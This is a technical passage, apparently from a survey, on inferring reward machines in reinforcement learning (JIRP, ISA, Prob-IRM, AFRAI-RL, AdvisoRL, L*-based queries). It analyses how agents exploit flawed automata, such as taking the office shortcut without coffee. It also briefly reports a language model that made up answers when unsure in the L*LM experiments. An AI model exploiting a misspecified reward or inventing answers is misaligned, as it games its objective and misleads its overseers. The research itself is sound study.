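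Methods that remove unnecessary orders can also remove such a rule. The cup and the letters are different objects, so TaPeR would probably treat the two pick-ups as independent. A permissive machine would also allow both orders unless the designer had included confidentiality in the planning model. Both methods rely on the physical requirements of a task, which may not reflect a rule about privacy or hygiene.

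A designer who can't find out whether the order matters has to weigh the risk of enforcing a needless order against the risk of dropping a real rule. In the corridor, where the agent can collect the mail again, the strict automaton lowers the return by about 0.10, whether or not the rule exists. If the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that "coffee first" is a safety rule, keeping the order is worthwhile when a violation would do more harm than losing about 2 in return, which is twice the reward for a delivery. A violation may well be that harmful with confidential letters, but it wouldn't be with forks and spoons, so there the designer should allow either order.

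### Rare routes and noisy sensors

Tolerating noise can make an automaton too strict even when the example traces include the valid alternative. A learner that must fit every trace can't ignore a valid order, however rare, but Prob-IRM, the system of Parac and colleagues, can, because it incurs only a finite penalty for each example it fails to fit. Rare examples get low penalties because they are often sensor errors, but they may also be valid routes that the agent seldom takes.

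Parac and colleagues show how this happens in a task where the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. Prob-IRM chooses the machine with the lowest total, where each edge adds 6 and each unexplained example adds its penalty. The example penalties sum to 10, so after one visit to each location, both are 5. A machine that accepts only A totals 11, with 6 for its edge and 5 for the unexplained visit to B. The correct machine needs two edges and totals 12, so Prob-IRM keeps the machine that accepts only A. After another visit to B, the penalties are about 3 for A and 7 for B, and the machine that accepts only B has the lowest total. Prob-IRM never chooses the correct machine, because the smaller penalty can't exceed 5 and one of the single-edge machines therefore always totals 11 or less.

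A higher total penalty across the example traces makes the learner less likely to drop a valid order. In the CoffeeMail test of different totals, each edge adds 2 to the score the learner minimises, and each condition on an edge adds 1. Adding the mail-first order to a coffee-first machine takes at least two more edges with one condition each, which adds 6. Suppose goal traces account for a third of the total penalty and one in ten of them is mail-first. With a total of 100, the mail-first traces have a combined penalty of about 3, so the learner gets a lower score by dropping that order. With the default total of 3,200, their penalty is about 107, so the learner keeps it. This may partly explain why machines learned with low totals failed to solve the task reliably, though the published learning curves don't show which orders those machines rejected.

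Training makes the imbalance worse because an agent that is good at the task keeps to a few efficient routes, so new goal traces increasingly show a single order. To counteract this, Prob-IRM adds traces it generates from its current machine, using the subsequence procedure described earlier. If the machine accepts both orders in CoffeeMail, its two paths to u_A produce nine different traces, of which two are goal traces (one for each order) and seven are incomplete. The mail-first order then stays in the record even if the agent always fetches the coffee first.

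The procedure can preserve an alternative but can't add one. A machine that accepts only coffee, mail and office in that order generates only subsequences of that path, and none of them has mail before coffee. The additional traces therefore reinforce the order the machine already requires. Their reduced weight slows this effect but doesn't reverse it.

Generated traces sped up learning in the earlier test with four coloured balls, but that task has only one valid order, so the test doesn't show whether the procedure protects valid alternatives.

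Two of Parac and colleagues' other tasks allow several orders. One is CoffeeMail, and the other has red, green and blue balls, where green must come after red but blue can come at any point. Agents with learned machines performed about as well on both tasks as agents with handcrafted ones. But the performance measure was undiscounted return, which is the same for short and long routes that finish in time. A machine that accepted only one of the valid orders could therefore have scored just as well.

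Sensor errors can also make a learner drop an order that the task requires. Röfer and colleagues simulated recognition errors by swapping similar events within a demonstration. A swap can create a false counterexample, and the older rule then drops a true requirement. With a 30% chance of such errors on their new tasks, the older rule's F1 score fell by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for TaPeR. Giving little weight to a single contradictory demonstration protects against these errors but also makes a learner slower to accept a valid order that only one person has shown.

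## Relearning the automaton when a trace contradicts it

Many learners start with almost no traces and collect more while the agent trains, instead of learning from a fixed set. If an episode's true rewards or outcome contradict the learned automaton, the learner uses the episode's trace as a counterexample to infer a new automaton. This works only if the agent receives the true rewards or outcomes during training.

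### The JIRP loop

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm JIRP, for "joint inference of reward machines and policies". It begins with an initial reward machine H, a table of value estimates for each state of H, and an empty record X. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run one episode. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate for H's current state, and sometimes a random one.
2. Note the episode's labels λ and the rewards ρ that the environment gave.
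3. Run H on λ and compare the predicted rewards H(λ) with ρ. If they match, discard the trace and return to step 1.
4. If they differ at any step, add the pair (λ, ρ) to X.
5. Find a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards of every trace in X. This becomes the new H.
6. Reset the value estimates and return to step 1.

Suppose H starts with a single state and always predicts 0 in the Coffee task. The first successful delivery is then the first trace to contradict it. The table shows how three counterexamples could lead to a machine that requires coffee.

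| Counterexample | True rewards | Smallest machines that fit the record |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | One state: every visit to the office earns 1 |
| ⟨{}, {}, {office}⟩ | 0, 0, 0 | Two states: either coffee or an odd number of empty labels makes the office pay |
| ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Two states: the office pays only after coffee |

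The first new machine is the office-alone machine, even if the agent has already visited the office many times without coffee. Those visits earned 0, as the original machine predicted, so JIRP discarded their traces. The agent has to make another such visit before JIRP can learn from it. The method of Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues for partially observable tasks instead collects traces from random actions before it learns its first machine.

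The second row shows that a counterexample can replace one error with another. One of the two possible machines switches between its states on every empty label and ignores coffee picked up in the state where reaching the office earns a reward. It predicts the right rewards for both recorded traces and for any uneventful walk from (4, 6) to the office without bumping into a wall, because such a walk produces an even number of empty labels. A single bump makes the number odd, and the machine then predicts a reward that doesn't come. ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' system, can't make this mistake if it deletes empty labels.

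### What happens to the agent's estimates

Resetting all the estimates discards what the agent has learned, so the practical version of JIRP copies an old state's estimates to a new state if the two are equivalent. Two states are equivalent if they output the same rewards for every possible label sequence from that point on. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values when both machines encode the true rewards.

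In the Coffee task, the office-alone machine has only one state, which gives a reward for every visit to the office. The "has the coffee" state of the next machine is equivalent to it if the machine never leaves that state and gives the same rewards there. The agent then keeps its estimates for getting to the office and needs new ones only for the state without coffee. But if the solver happened to send the machine back to the start after a delivery, the states would not be equivalent and no estimates would transfer.

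The old and new initial states are never equivalent, because the two machines predict different rewards for the counterexample. Transfer therefore helps most with the later stages of a task.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues decided against this method. They argue that transfer should depend on which subgoals a policy pursues, and a policy for one automaton state may pursue different subgoals depending on the agent's cell. When the automaton changes, their version of Q-learning resets everything, while their hierarchical method keeps its sub-policies, such as "go to the coffee machine", and resets only the controller that chooses among them. In one run of the Coffee task, ISA learned an automaton around episode 300. The hierarchical agent recovered quickly, while the Q-learning agent took some more episodes to catch up.

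### ISA's three triggers

JIRP compares rewards after an episode ends. ISA checks the automaton after every step, using only whether the episode has ended and whether the agent has reached the goal. It relearns the automaton in three cases:

- The agent has reached the goal, but the automaton is not in the accepting state u_A.
- The episode has ended in failure, but the automaton is not in the rejecting state u_R.
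- The episode is still running, but the automaton is in u_A or u_R.

ISA then records the trace up to that step. If no automaton of the current size fits all the recorded traces, ISA adds a state and tries again. It ends the episode and starts the next one with the new automaton.

The initial automaton has no edges, so it neither accepts nor rejects anything. ISA waits for the first goal trace before it learns an automaton, because it would otherwise spend a lot of time refining the ways to fail. The next table shows one possible run on the Coffee task, with empty labels removed.

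| Trace | Outcome so far | State of the old automaton | What the new automaton does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | Goal | u₀ | Accepts after any event |
| ⟨{coffee}⟩ | Still running | u_A | Accepts at the office |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | Still running | u_A | Accepts after any two events |
| ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩ | Still running | u_A | Accepts after coffee and then any event |
| ⟨{coffee}, {mail}⟩ | Still running | u_A | Accepts after coffee and then office |
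| ⟨{decoration}⟩ | Failure | u₀ | Also rejects a decoration broken before coffee |
| ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}⟩ | Failure | u₁ | Also rejects a decoration broken after coffee |

This run needs seven traces. In experiments by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, learning the final Coffee automaton took 8.7 traces on average, including 2.4 goal traces. One goal trace is often not enough because some of the random grids have coffee and the office in the same cell, which requires a separate path to u_A. CoffeeMail has more such paths, and learning its automaton took 29.0 traces on average.

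ISA eventually stops relearning if its search space is finite and contains the right automaton. Each new automaton fits all the earlier counterexamples, so ISA never returns to one it has ruled out. The final automaton may still be wrong, however, because relearning also stops if the agent no longer does anything that would reveal an error.

### Exploitation as a test

The office-alone automaton fails on the third row of the ISA table. It rewards an agent for going straight to the office, but the episode continues when the agent arrives without coffee. The agent's first use of the shortcut therefore produces the trace that contradicts the automaton.

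An agent trained on the automaton's rewards looks for the sequences that the automaton rewards most. If the automaton wrongly rewards one of these and the agent can reach it, the agent's search for reward tends to expose the error. The agent has no such incentive to try sequences that the automaton wrongly leaves unrewarded. The next section discusses these and other errors that the relearning loop can miss.

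The test also requires the agent to do the wrong thing at least once. An undelivered coffee does little harm, but the same procedure would be unacceptable if the shortcut could injure someone.

### JIRP's convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually learns a machine that gives the right reward for every attainable label sequence, and that the agent converges to an optimal policy. The proof requires a search that always returns a smallest consistent machine. It also requires the agent to keep exploring, so that it eventually tries every attainable sequence up to the length of an episode. Finally, an episode must last at least

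2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine.

JIRP can learn only finitely many machines, because a smallest consistent machine is never larger than the true one and JIRP never relearns a machine that a counterexample has ruled out. It therefore eventually learns a last machine, which must be correct. If this machine gave a wrong reward on some attainable sequence, it would also give a wrong reward on a sequence no longer than the bound. The agent would eventually try that sequence and produce another counterexample, so the machine would not be the last.

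For OfficeWorld, which has 108 cells, and a true machine with four states, the bound is 2¹⁰⁹ × 5 − 1, or about 3.2 × 10³³ steps per episode. At a billion steps per second, one episode would take about 10¹⁷ years. The experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps.

The bound is so large because the proof converts the environment into a deterministic automaton over labels, which can need 2^|M| states. Counting combinations of cells and machine states directly gives a much lower bound. The agent is in one of 108 cells and each of the two machines is in one of at most four states, so there are at most 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 combinations. The shortest route to a reward on which the machines disagree never repeats a combination, so it has at most 1,728 steps, and episodes of that length would be enough to reveal any error.

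The time needed to find a counterexample is a more serious obstacle than episode length. If an agent with four actions explores with probability 0.1, it takes any particular non-preferred action with probability 0.025. If a counterexample requires ten such actions in a row, the chance of seeing it from a given starting point is about 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem still holds because it allows infinitely many episodes.

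Inferring machines in batches and transferring estimates preserve the guarantee, but using RPNI-RM, the fast state-merging algorithm, does not. RPNI-RM can return machines larger than the true one, so the first part of the proof no longer limits the number of machines learned.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that JIRP will recover the true machine. As in the driving task, the final machine may differ from the true one on sequences that the environment can't produce.

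### Early results

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in 2019 on the driving task, four OfficeWorld tasks and four crafting tasks in a 21-by-21 grid based on Minecraft. They ran each method ten times. All runs used state merging, so the results come from the version without the convergence guarantee.

| Environment | Steps before JIRP's policies became optimal | Results of the two baselines |
|---|---|---|
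| Driving | Within 100,000 | Almost no reward in up to 2 million steps |
| OfficeWorld | Within 150,000 | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | Within 400,000 | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

The two baselines were Q-learning with an added record of which events had occurred, and a hierarchical learner that chose which event to pursue next. The record is enough for the Coffee task, but it doesn't capture order or repetition. For example, one OfficeWorld task is to visit the office, fetch coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail. Once the agent has visited both the office and the coffee machine, the record is the same whichever came first, although the agent's next move should be different. The record also doesn't include how long the car has stopped, which the driving task depends on.

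Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared ISA with agents that had handcrafted automata from the start. Over 20 runs per task, ISA's agents eventually earned similar rewards on the OfficeWorld tasks and most CraftWorld tasks. They sometimes took longer, especially on VisitABCD, where ISA had to relearn the automaton several times before it became stable. Results were also close in WaterWorld, where the agent moves among coloured balls in continuous space and has to touch certain colours in order.

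Extra rewards for progress through the automaton helped agents find counterexamples earlier in OfficeWorld. This left them more time to train after the automaton last changed.

Relearning took more traces and much more time on longer tasks. In CraftWorld, making a plank takes two steps, and ISA needed an average of 4.4 traces and 0.2 seconds of automaton learning. Collecting a gem takes five steps, and in the runs that finished, ISA needed an average of 116.8 traces and about 1.7 hours. Another 9 of the 20 runs failed because learning a single automaton took more than two hours. Failed runs counted as earning no reward, which lowered ISA's average reward relative to the handcrafted automaton's.

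### Noisy rewards

JIRP and ISA treat every contradiction as proof that the automaton is wrong. This fails if the reward is noisy. For example, the reward for a delivery might be 0.95 one day and 1.02 the next, after the same labels. Step 5 of JIRP then has no solution. If the two traces differ in some irrelevant way, such as an extra empty label, a machine can fit both by adding states, but the added states fit only noise.

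*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, first presented at a conference in 2022, adapts the loop to this situation. A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution on each transition, and the environment draws the reward from it. In the paper's mining example, an agent fetches equipment, finds gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary. The designer has to know a limit ε on how far a reward can be from its expected value. The machine is consistent with a trace if every observed reward r satisfies

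|r − expected reward| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1 and an expected reward of 1, both deliveries are consistent with the same transition. A reward of 0 for reaching the office without coffee is not consistent with it, so it still refutes the office-alone machine. When a trace contradicts the machine, the algorithm adjusts the expected rewards or, if necessary, learns a machine with a different structure. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise and than a simple method that tries to average it out.

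The tolerance can also hide an error. Suppose a delivery earns anything from 0 to 2, with an average of 1, so that ε = 1. A machine that assigns an expected reward of 1 to reaching the office, with or without coffee, is consistent with every delivery. It is also consistent with a reward of exactly 0 for arriving without coffee, so arriving without coffee never produces a counterexample.

The paper rules out such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same expected value whenever an interval of width 2ε can contain all their possible rewards. Here an interval from 0 to 2 contains both the rewards for deliveries and the zero for the shortcut, but the average reward is 1 for deliveries and 0 for the shortcut. The assumption therefore fails, and the algorithm no longer guarantees that the agent will eventually learn an optimal policy.

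### Noisy labels

A faulty sensor can produce a false counterexample even when the rewards are exact. If the coffee sensor misses the coffee during a proper delivery, ⟨{office}⟩ is added to the record as a goal trace. ISA would then have to learn an automaton that accepts this trace, which brings back the shortcut. If ⟨{office}⟩ is already in the record as an incomplete trace, no automaton can fit both labels.

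Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore doesn't relearn after a single contradiction. It tracks the probability that the machine is in each of its states. At the end of an episode, it adds up the probabilities of the states that match the true outcome, and calculates the error

−ln(probability of the true outcome).

The method checks whether to relearn the automaton when the average error since the last attempt exceeds 0.6, which happens when the automaton typically gives the true outcome a probability below about 55%.

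Suppose Prob-IRM has learned the office-alone machine, and a detection of the office is right 90% of the time. When the agent takes the shortcut of going to the office without coffee, the machine is in u_A with probability 0.9, but the task is incomplete. The machine assigns this outcome a probability of 0.1, so the error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If all other episodes have an error close to zero, the average exceeds the threshold of 0.6 once the agent takes the shortcut in more than 26% of episodes. An occasional shortcut isn't enough to trigger relearning, but an agent that learns to exploit the machine takes the shortcut more and more often, which pushes the average over the threshold.

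With perfect sensors, the machine can assign the true outcome a probability of zero. The error is then infinite, so one contradiction is in principle enough to trigger relearning, as in ISA.

Two further rules prevent needless changes. Prob-IRM waits for a minimum number of episodes between relearning attempts, and it keeps the current machine unless the new one has a better score. The score combines the machine's size with the penalties for examples it fails to explain. In tests on CoffeeMail with thresholds from 0 to 2, these rules made the exact threshold fairly unimportant. Prob-IRM also gives the solver a fixed maximum of ten states. ISA adds states only when no smaller automaton fits, which would stop too early here because the solver can always keep a small machine by treating the difficult examples as noise.

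Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, a handcrafted machine and an agent with a recurrent neural network for memory. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in CoffeeMail, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. They tested these sensors at accuracies of 100%, 90% and 80%.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and CoffeeMail | Close to the handcrafted machine at all three accuracies | Good only without noise |
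| VisitABCD | Succeeds at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good only without noise |
| Three WaterWorld tasks | Succeeds at all three accuracies | Good only without noise on two tasks, fails on the third |

The recurrent agent never learned to solve the OfficeWorld tasks reliably, and it solved two of the WaterWorld tasks more slowly than Prob-IRM. ISA failed on the third WaterWorld task even with perfect sensors, but this may be due more to the experimental setup than to its method. The experimenters gave ISA all the contradictory traces from a round of training at once, and the solver ran out of time. ISA solved this task in its original experiments, which added one counterexample at a time.

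Prob-IRM's main weakness was long tasks with poor sensors. With 80% accurate sensors, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each of five necessary detections has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time, even without counting false alarms. The learner therefore gets few successful traces without sensor errors.

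A learner that tolerates noise also loses ISA's guarantee that relearning will stop. In ISA, every new automaton has to fit all the earlier counterexamples. A Prob-IRM machine can fail to fit an example that an earlier machine fit, so Prob-IRM can return to a machine it had replaced. Parac and colleagues show that in their task of visiting either A or B, Prob-IRM can alternate indefinitely between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B.

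The switches become rarer because a longer record takes more new traces to outweigh. In their example, the second to fifth machines require 2 new traces each, the tenth requires 7 and the hundredth about 500 million. In practice, the switching would soon stop, but the machine then in use would still reject one of the two valid locations.

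## Errors that the agent's own traces do not show, and asking for the missing evidence

Relearning corrects only the errors that the agent encounters. An agent seeking reward tends to find sequences that the automaton wrongly rewards, but it has no reason to try those that the automaton wrongly fails to reward.

### Why missing rewards stay hidden

The CoffeeMail automaton needlessly requires the agent to collect coffee before mail. The trained agent collects them in that order and earns the reward of 1 that the automaton predicts, so every episode agrees with the automaton.

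Collecting the mail first isn't enough to contradict it. Once the agent has the coffee, it goes back for the mail and again earns the predicted 1. The contradiction appears only if the agent enters the office straight after ⟨{mail}, {coffee}⟩. Say this takes four moves against the agent's policy: two to reach the mail early and two to enter the office instead of turning back. With four actions and a 10% exploration rate, each of these moves has a probability of 0.025, so the chance of all four is

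0.025⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁷,

or about once in 2.6 million attempts. With one attempt per 12-step episode, that is about 31 million steps. JIRP's policies in OfficeWorld became optimal within 150,000.

An agent that still moves entirely at random makes the same four moves once in 256 attempts, so evidence for alternative routes comes mostly from early training.

Wrong rewards can stay hidden too, if the wrongly rewarded route is longer than the proper one and the agent never takes it.

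### Contradictions need a second source of reward

An automaton learned from demonstrations is often the only source of reward. The learner then has no true rewards to compare it with, so no trace can contradict it. The error becomes harder to remove if the designer records traces from an agent trained on the office-alone automaton as successes.

The second source can be modest, like the signals that ISA uses. If an agent always takes the shortcut, a person who checks one episode in 100 for an actual cup of coffee would catch it after 100 episodes on average. The same person would never find fault with the coffee-first agent, because all its deliveries are correct.

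When the automaton lacks a safety constraint, the agent has to cause the accident to produce a trace that contradicts the automaton, as when an agent using ISA breaks the decorations. A person can provide the same information without any damage by judging a description of that trace.

### Membership and equivalence queries

In active learning, the learner chooses which traces to ask about. The standard algorithm, L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, relies on a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a single sequence belongs to the target set, which here means whether it earns the reward. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or responds with a counterexample (*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, 2026).

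L\* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Histories with identical rows share a state. The accompanying table shows part of L\*'s table for the Coffee task after one successful delivery, with only the coffee and office events.

| History | Rewarded already? | Rewarded if the office comes next? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | u₀ |
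| ⟨{coffee}⟩ | No | Yes | u₁ |
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | Yes | Yes | u_A |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | No | No | u₀ |

L\* has to query the trace ⟨{office}⟩ to complete the first row, whether or not the agent has produced it. A passive learner that lacks this trace can drop the coffee step.

Membership queries give less protection against an automaton that requires an unnecessary order. In CoffeeMail, suppose L\* starts from ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩. It needs only three columns to separate the stages of this delivery: no continuation, ⟨{office}⟩, and ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩. Neither the empty history nor ⟨{mail}⟩ gets a reward in any of these columns, so L\* gives them the same state and proposes the coffee-first automaton. It learns about ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ only if an equivalence query reveals the error.

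Equivalence queries are the harder kind to answer. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) note in *L\*LM* that these queries are often impossible to implement in practice, so learners commonly use random tests or compare several candidate automata instead.

### An agent that answers queries by acting

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapt L\* to an agent that has no teacher but receives true rewards. In their algorithm, AFRAI-RL, each membership query pairs labels with rewards. For example, ({coffee}, 0), ({office}, 1) stands for the question of whether the environment gives 0 for the coffee and then 1 for the office. The algorithm finds the answer as follows:

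1. Search the recorded traces. If one begins with the queried sequence, the answer is yes. If one has the same labels but a different reward at some step, the answer is no.
2. If no trace settles the question, build a temporary reward machine that gives 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the sequence. Train the agent on this machine, with separate value estimates so that the detour doesn't disturb what it has learned about the task.
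3. If the agent produces the labels, compare the environment's rewards with the queried ones and answer yes or no.
4. If 500 episodes don't settle the question, answer no for now. Change this to yes if a later trace begins with the queried sequence.

Step 2 gives the agent a reason to try a sequence that the current automaton doesn't reward. But if the query contains {decoration}, the temporary machine rewards the agent for breaking a decoration. This is acceptable in a simulator, but in a real office a person should answer such queries.

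The default answer in step 4 does no harm if the environment can't produce the sequence, but it is a guess if the sequence is only difficult to produce. For the query ({mail}, 0), ({coffee}, 0), ({office}, 1), the default "no" means that getting the mail first earns no reward, which is the error the query could have corrected. The same query with 0 as the last reward also gets "no" by default, so the table can end up with both possible rewards ruled out for the same labels.

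AFRAI-RL answers equivalence queries by training the agent on the current machine until the true rewards contradict it. In the CoffeeMail example, whether the agent discovers the mail-first order therefore again depends largely on chance.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested AFRAI-RL in OfficeWorld and the Minecraft-based crafting environment, with ten runs per task. The table shows the average number of training steps before AFRAI-RL's policy became optimal, next to the result for JIRP using exact search.

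| Task | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A, B, A, C | 0.2 million | Not within 1 million |
| Visit B, C, A, then repeat | 1.8 million | Not within 2 million |
| Visit C, B, A, B, C, A | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Make a hammer | 0.19 million | Not within 0.4 million |
| Make a spear | 0.17 million | Not within 0.25 million |

Two other baselines, one of which also learns reward machines, did not converge on any of the tasks. The paper describes its smallest advantage as converging "88.8% faster", but 4.0 million steps is 89% of 4.5 million, or 11% fewer steps.

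These results show that choosing traces can speed up learning, but not how well AFRAI-RL finds valid alternatives, because every task has a single fixed order. They also provide little evidence about the default answer. In the crafting tasks, reaching the limit of 500 episodes at 400 steps each takes 200,000 steps, more than the average run needed to converge. If the step counts include query episodes, few queries can have reached the limit before convergence.

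The paper also proves that AFRAI-RL almost surely finds a machine that is right on all attainable sequences, under the same impractical episode-length condition as JIRP's theorem.

### What an expert's choices reveal without rewards

An expert's behaviour contains information about the intended machine even without true rewards. An expert at cell (4, 6) in OfficeWorld steps left if it still needs the coffee and down if it already has it. Because the cell is the same, the difference must come from the expert's memory of the task, so the two histories must lead to different machine states.

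*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) turns this into a general method. The paper is the published version of the work on patrolling and block stacking described earlier. If the expert chooses actions with different probabilities in the same cell after two label histories, the method requires those histories to end in different machine states. A SAT solver then finds the smallest machine that meets all these requirements, and a further step finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

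The reverse inference isn't valid, because an expert can behave identically in two different machine states. The method can therefore identify the true machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies make the same choices after every history the environment can produce. This is why a three-state machine also fits the block-stacking task, whose true machine has four states.

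The main theorem gives a sufficient amount of data. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most n, it is enough to know the expert's policy for all label histories of up to

|S| × n²

steps. For OfficeWorld's 108 cells and a machine with up to four states, this is 1,728 steps. The bound is usually far too high. It is 256 for the four-room patrol, where histories of six steps were enough.

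The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is known exactly and is optimal for a goal that combines reward with some randomness. With a finite set of demonstrations, chance differences in the expert's choices can look like real ones. Shehab and colleagues therefore keep only differences that pass a statistical test and let the solver ignore a few of them. They tried this on a simulated robot arm that touches three targets in order, using one million trajectories. Under the strictest test, 882 pairs of histories passed, of which 1.36%, or about 12, were wrong. The solver found no machine that satisfied every pair, but when it could leave some unsatisfied, it found the same two machines as it did with the wrong pairs removed.

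In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by Shehab and colleagues, the learner has even less information because it doesn't know the labels either. The same depth, |S| × n², is still sufficient, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The active method begins with short histories and collects many candidate machines that fit them. It then looks for pairs of longer trajectories that end in the same cell, where half of the candidates put both trajectories in the same machine state and half put them in different states. The learner checks the expert's policy after each trajectory and, if the expert's choices differ, eliminates the candidates that put both in the same state. It can't eliminate any candidates if the choices are the same.

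| | Pick up and drop off | Patrol four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after short histories | More than 150,000 | 1,152 |
| Trials that found the true machine | 15 of 15, by depth 12 | 29 of 30, by depth 13 |
| Same number of randomly chosen pairs | Little progress by depth 20 | 378 candidates left on average |

With the larger of two sample sizes of candidates, the active method took about an hour on the patrol and stored 292,000 pairs that separate states, while the exhaustive method took two hours and stored 414 million.

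Choosing the history matters for the coffee-first error because demonstrators who always fetch the coffee first never arrive at the coffee machine with the mail in hand. If the learner can put an expert in that situation and the expert goes to the office, then either order counts. Going back to the mail instead would suggest that the order matters. This requires an expert who is available to respond to unfamiliar situations and who follows the task rather than habit.

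### Advice about what can earn a reward

A designer who can't specify the whole reward machine may still know part of it. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) extends JIRP to use such knowledge in an algorithm called AdvisoRL. Each piece of advice is a small automaton that accepts every label sequence that might earn a positive reward. The learner searches for the smallest reward machine that fits the counterexamples and never gives a positive reward for a sequence the advice rejects.

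The advice "coffee, then eventually office" rules out the machine that rewards office alone, before the agent has tried that shortcut. But advice only limits what can earn a reward, so the learned machine may still fail to reward coffee followed by office. Correct advice can therefore prevent over-generalisation but can't directly correct a missing reward. Neider and colleagues leave advice that requires a reward to future work.

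AdvisoRL was tested on an OfficeWorld task in which the agent visits B, D, B and G in that order. Each piece of advice listed some of these visits in order. The steps and times are medians over 30 runs.

| Advice | Steps to an optimal policy | Time spent inferring machines | Average number of inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| B | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| B, D | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
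| B, D, B | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| B, D, B, G | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Naming only the final location, G, reduced the number of training steps but increased the inference time.

Advice can also add memory that the agent needs but that counterexamples would never reveal. In a simplified taxi task, the agent carries a passenger from A to B, and one label occurs exactly when the passenger is at B. The smallest machine rewards that label and predicts every reward correctly, so no counterexample triggers relearning. But the machine doesn't record whether the taxi has picked up the passenger, and the agent never learns the task. With the advice that a rewarded sequence must include the taxi standing at A after the passenger has left A, the machine tracks the pickup and the agent reaches the optimal reward.

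If a trace earns a positive reward that the advice rules out, AdvisoRL discards the advice. Neider and colleagues report that it quickly eliminated incorrect advice and still converged, but they give no figures and don't describe the advice. How quickly AdvisoRL eliminates bad advice should depend on the mistake. Suppose a designer wrongly advises that coffee must come before mail. Only a delivery with the mail first can refute this, and an agent that follows the resulting machine has no reason to make one. AdvisoRL's convergence theorem still applies, but like JIRP's, it sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

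### Asking people to judge traces

Few people can tell whether an automaton captures what they want, so Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, design their learner for the many who can judge whether a described delivery is acceptable. It uses only membership queries and optional questions in ordinary language.

The learner lists all the temporal-logic formulas up to a certain size that fit the traces labelled so far, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then looks for a trace that either the hypothesis or another formula from the list accepts and the other rejects. A person labels this trace, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If no trace separates the two formulas, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the second one without asking the person. In a known environment, the learner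 considers only traces that the environment can produce.

This procedure treats generalising too much and generalising too little alike. If the hypothesis is "eventually office" and a rival is "coffee, then eventually office", the trace ⟨{office}⟩ separates them. If the hypothesis requires coffee before mail and a rival allows either order, the trace ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ separates them. No agent has to carry out the traces, so asking about one in which a decoration is broken does no harm.

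Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas, 16 of them in OfficeWorld and three other standard environments, with up to 5.1 million candidates. The learner identified all 36 when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. After ten labelled traces, it needed on average 6.2 more labels when any trace was allowed and 2.5 more in the environments.

Correct hints, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of queries by up to 16%. If a hint only changes the order in which the learner considers competing formulas, a wrong one can lead to unnecessary queries but can't exclude the right formula. If the learner searches only the formulas that match the hint, a wrong hint may lead it to settle on a wrong formula that fits all the labels.

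The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled traces correctly, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one. A real person would make mistakes, and one wrong label deletes the right formula from the list. Someone who mislabels 5% of traces has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 labels.

### Language models as teachers

A language model that has read a description of the task can answer far more questions than a person would. In the *L\*LM* experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked one whether sequences of coloured tiles were acceptable. At first the model had to answer yes or no, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. The resulting automata had features that neither the description nor the examples justified. Letting the model answer "unsure", so the learner could move on to another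 question, greatly improved the results.

In their main example, a robot must avoid lava and reach a charging tile, but the designer forgets to write that a wet robot must dry off before it charges. A model that has read only the description has no basis for answering questions about this rule. But the demonstrations contain evidence of it, because a robot that slips into water detours to the drying tile. Neither source alone was enough to find the right automaton consistently. When the model answers "unsure", the method can still use the demonstrations to answer the question. Standard L\* can't process "unsure", so the researchers counted it as "no" in the comparison runs.

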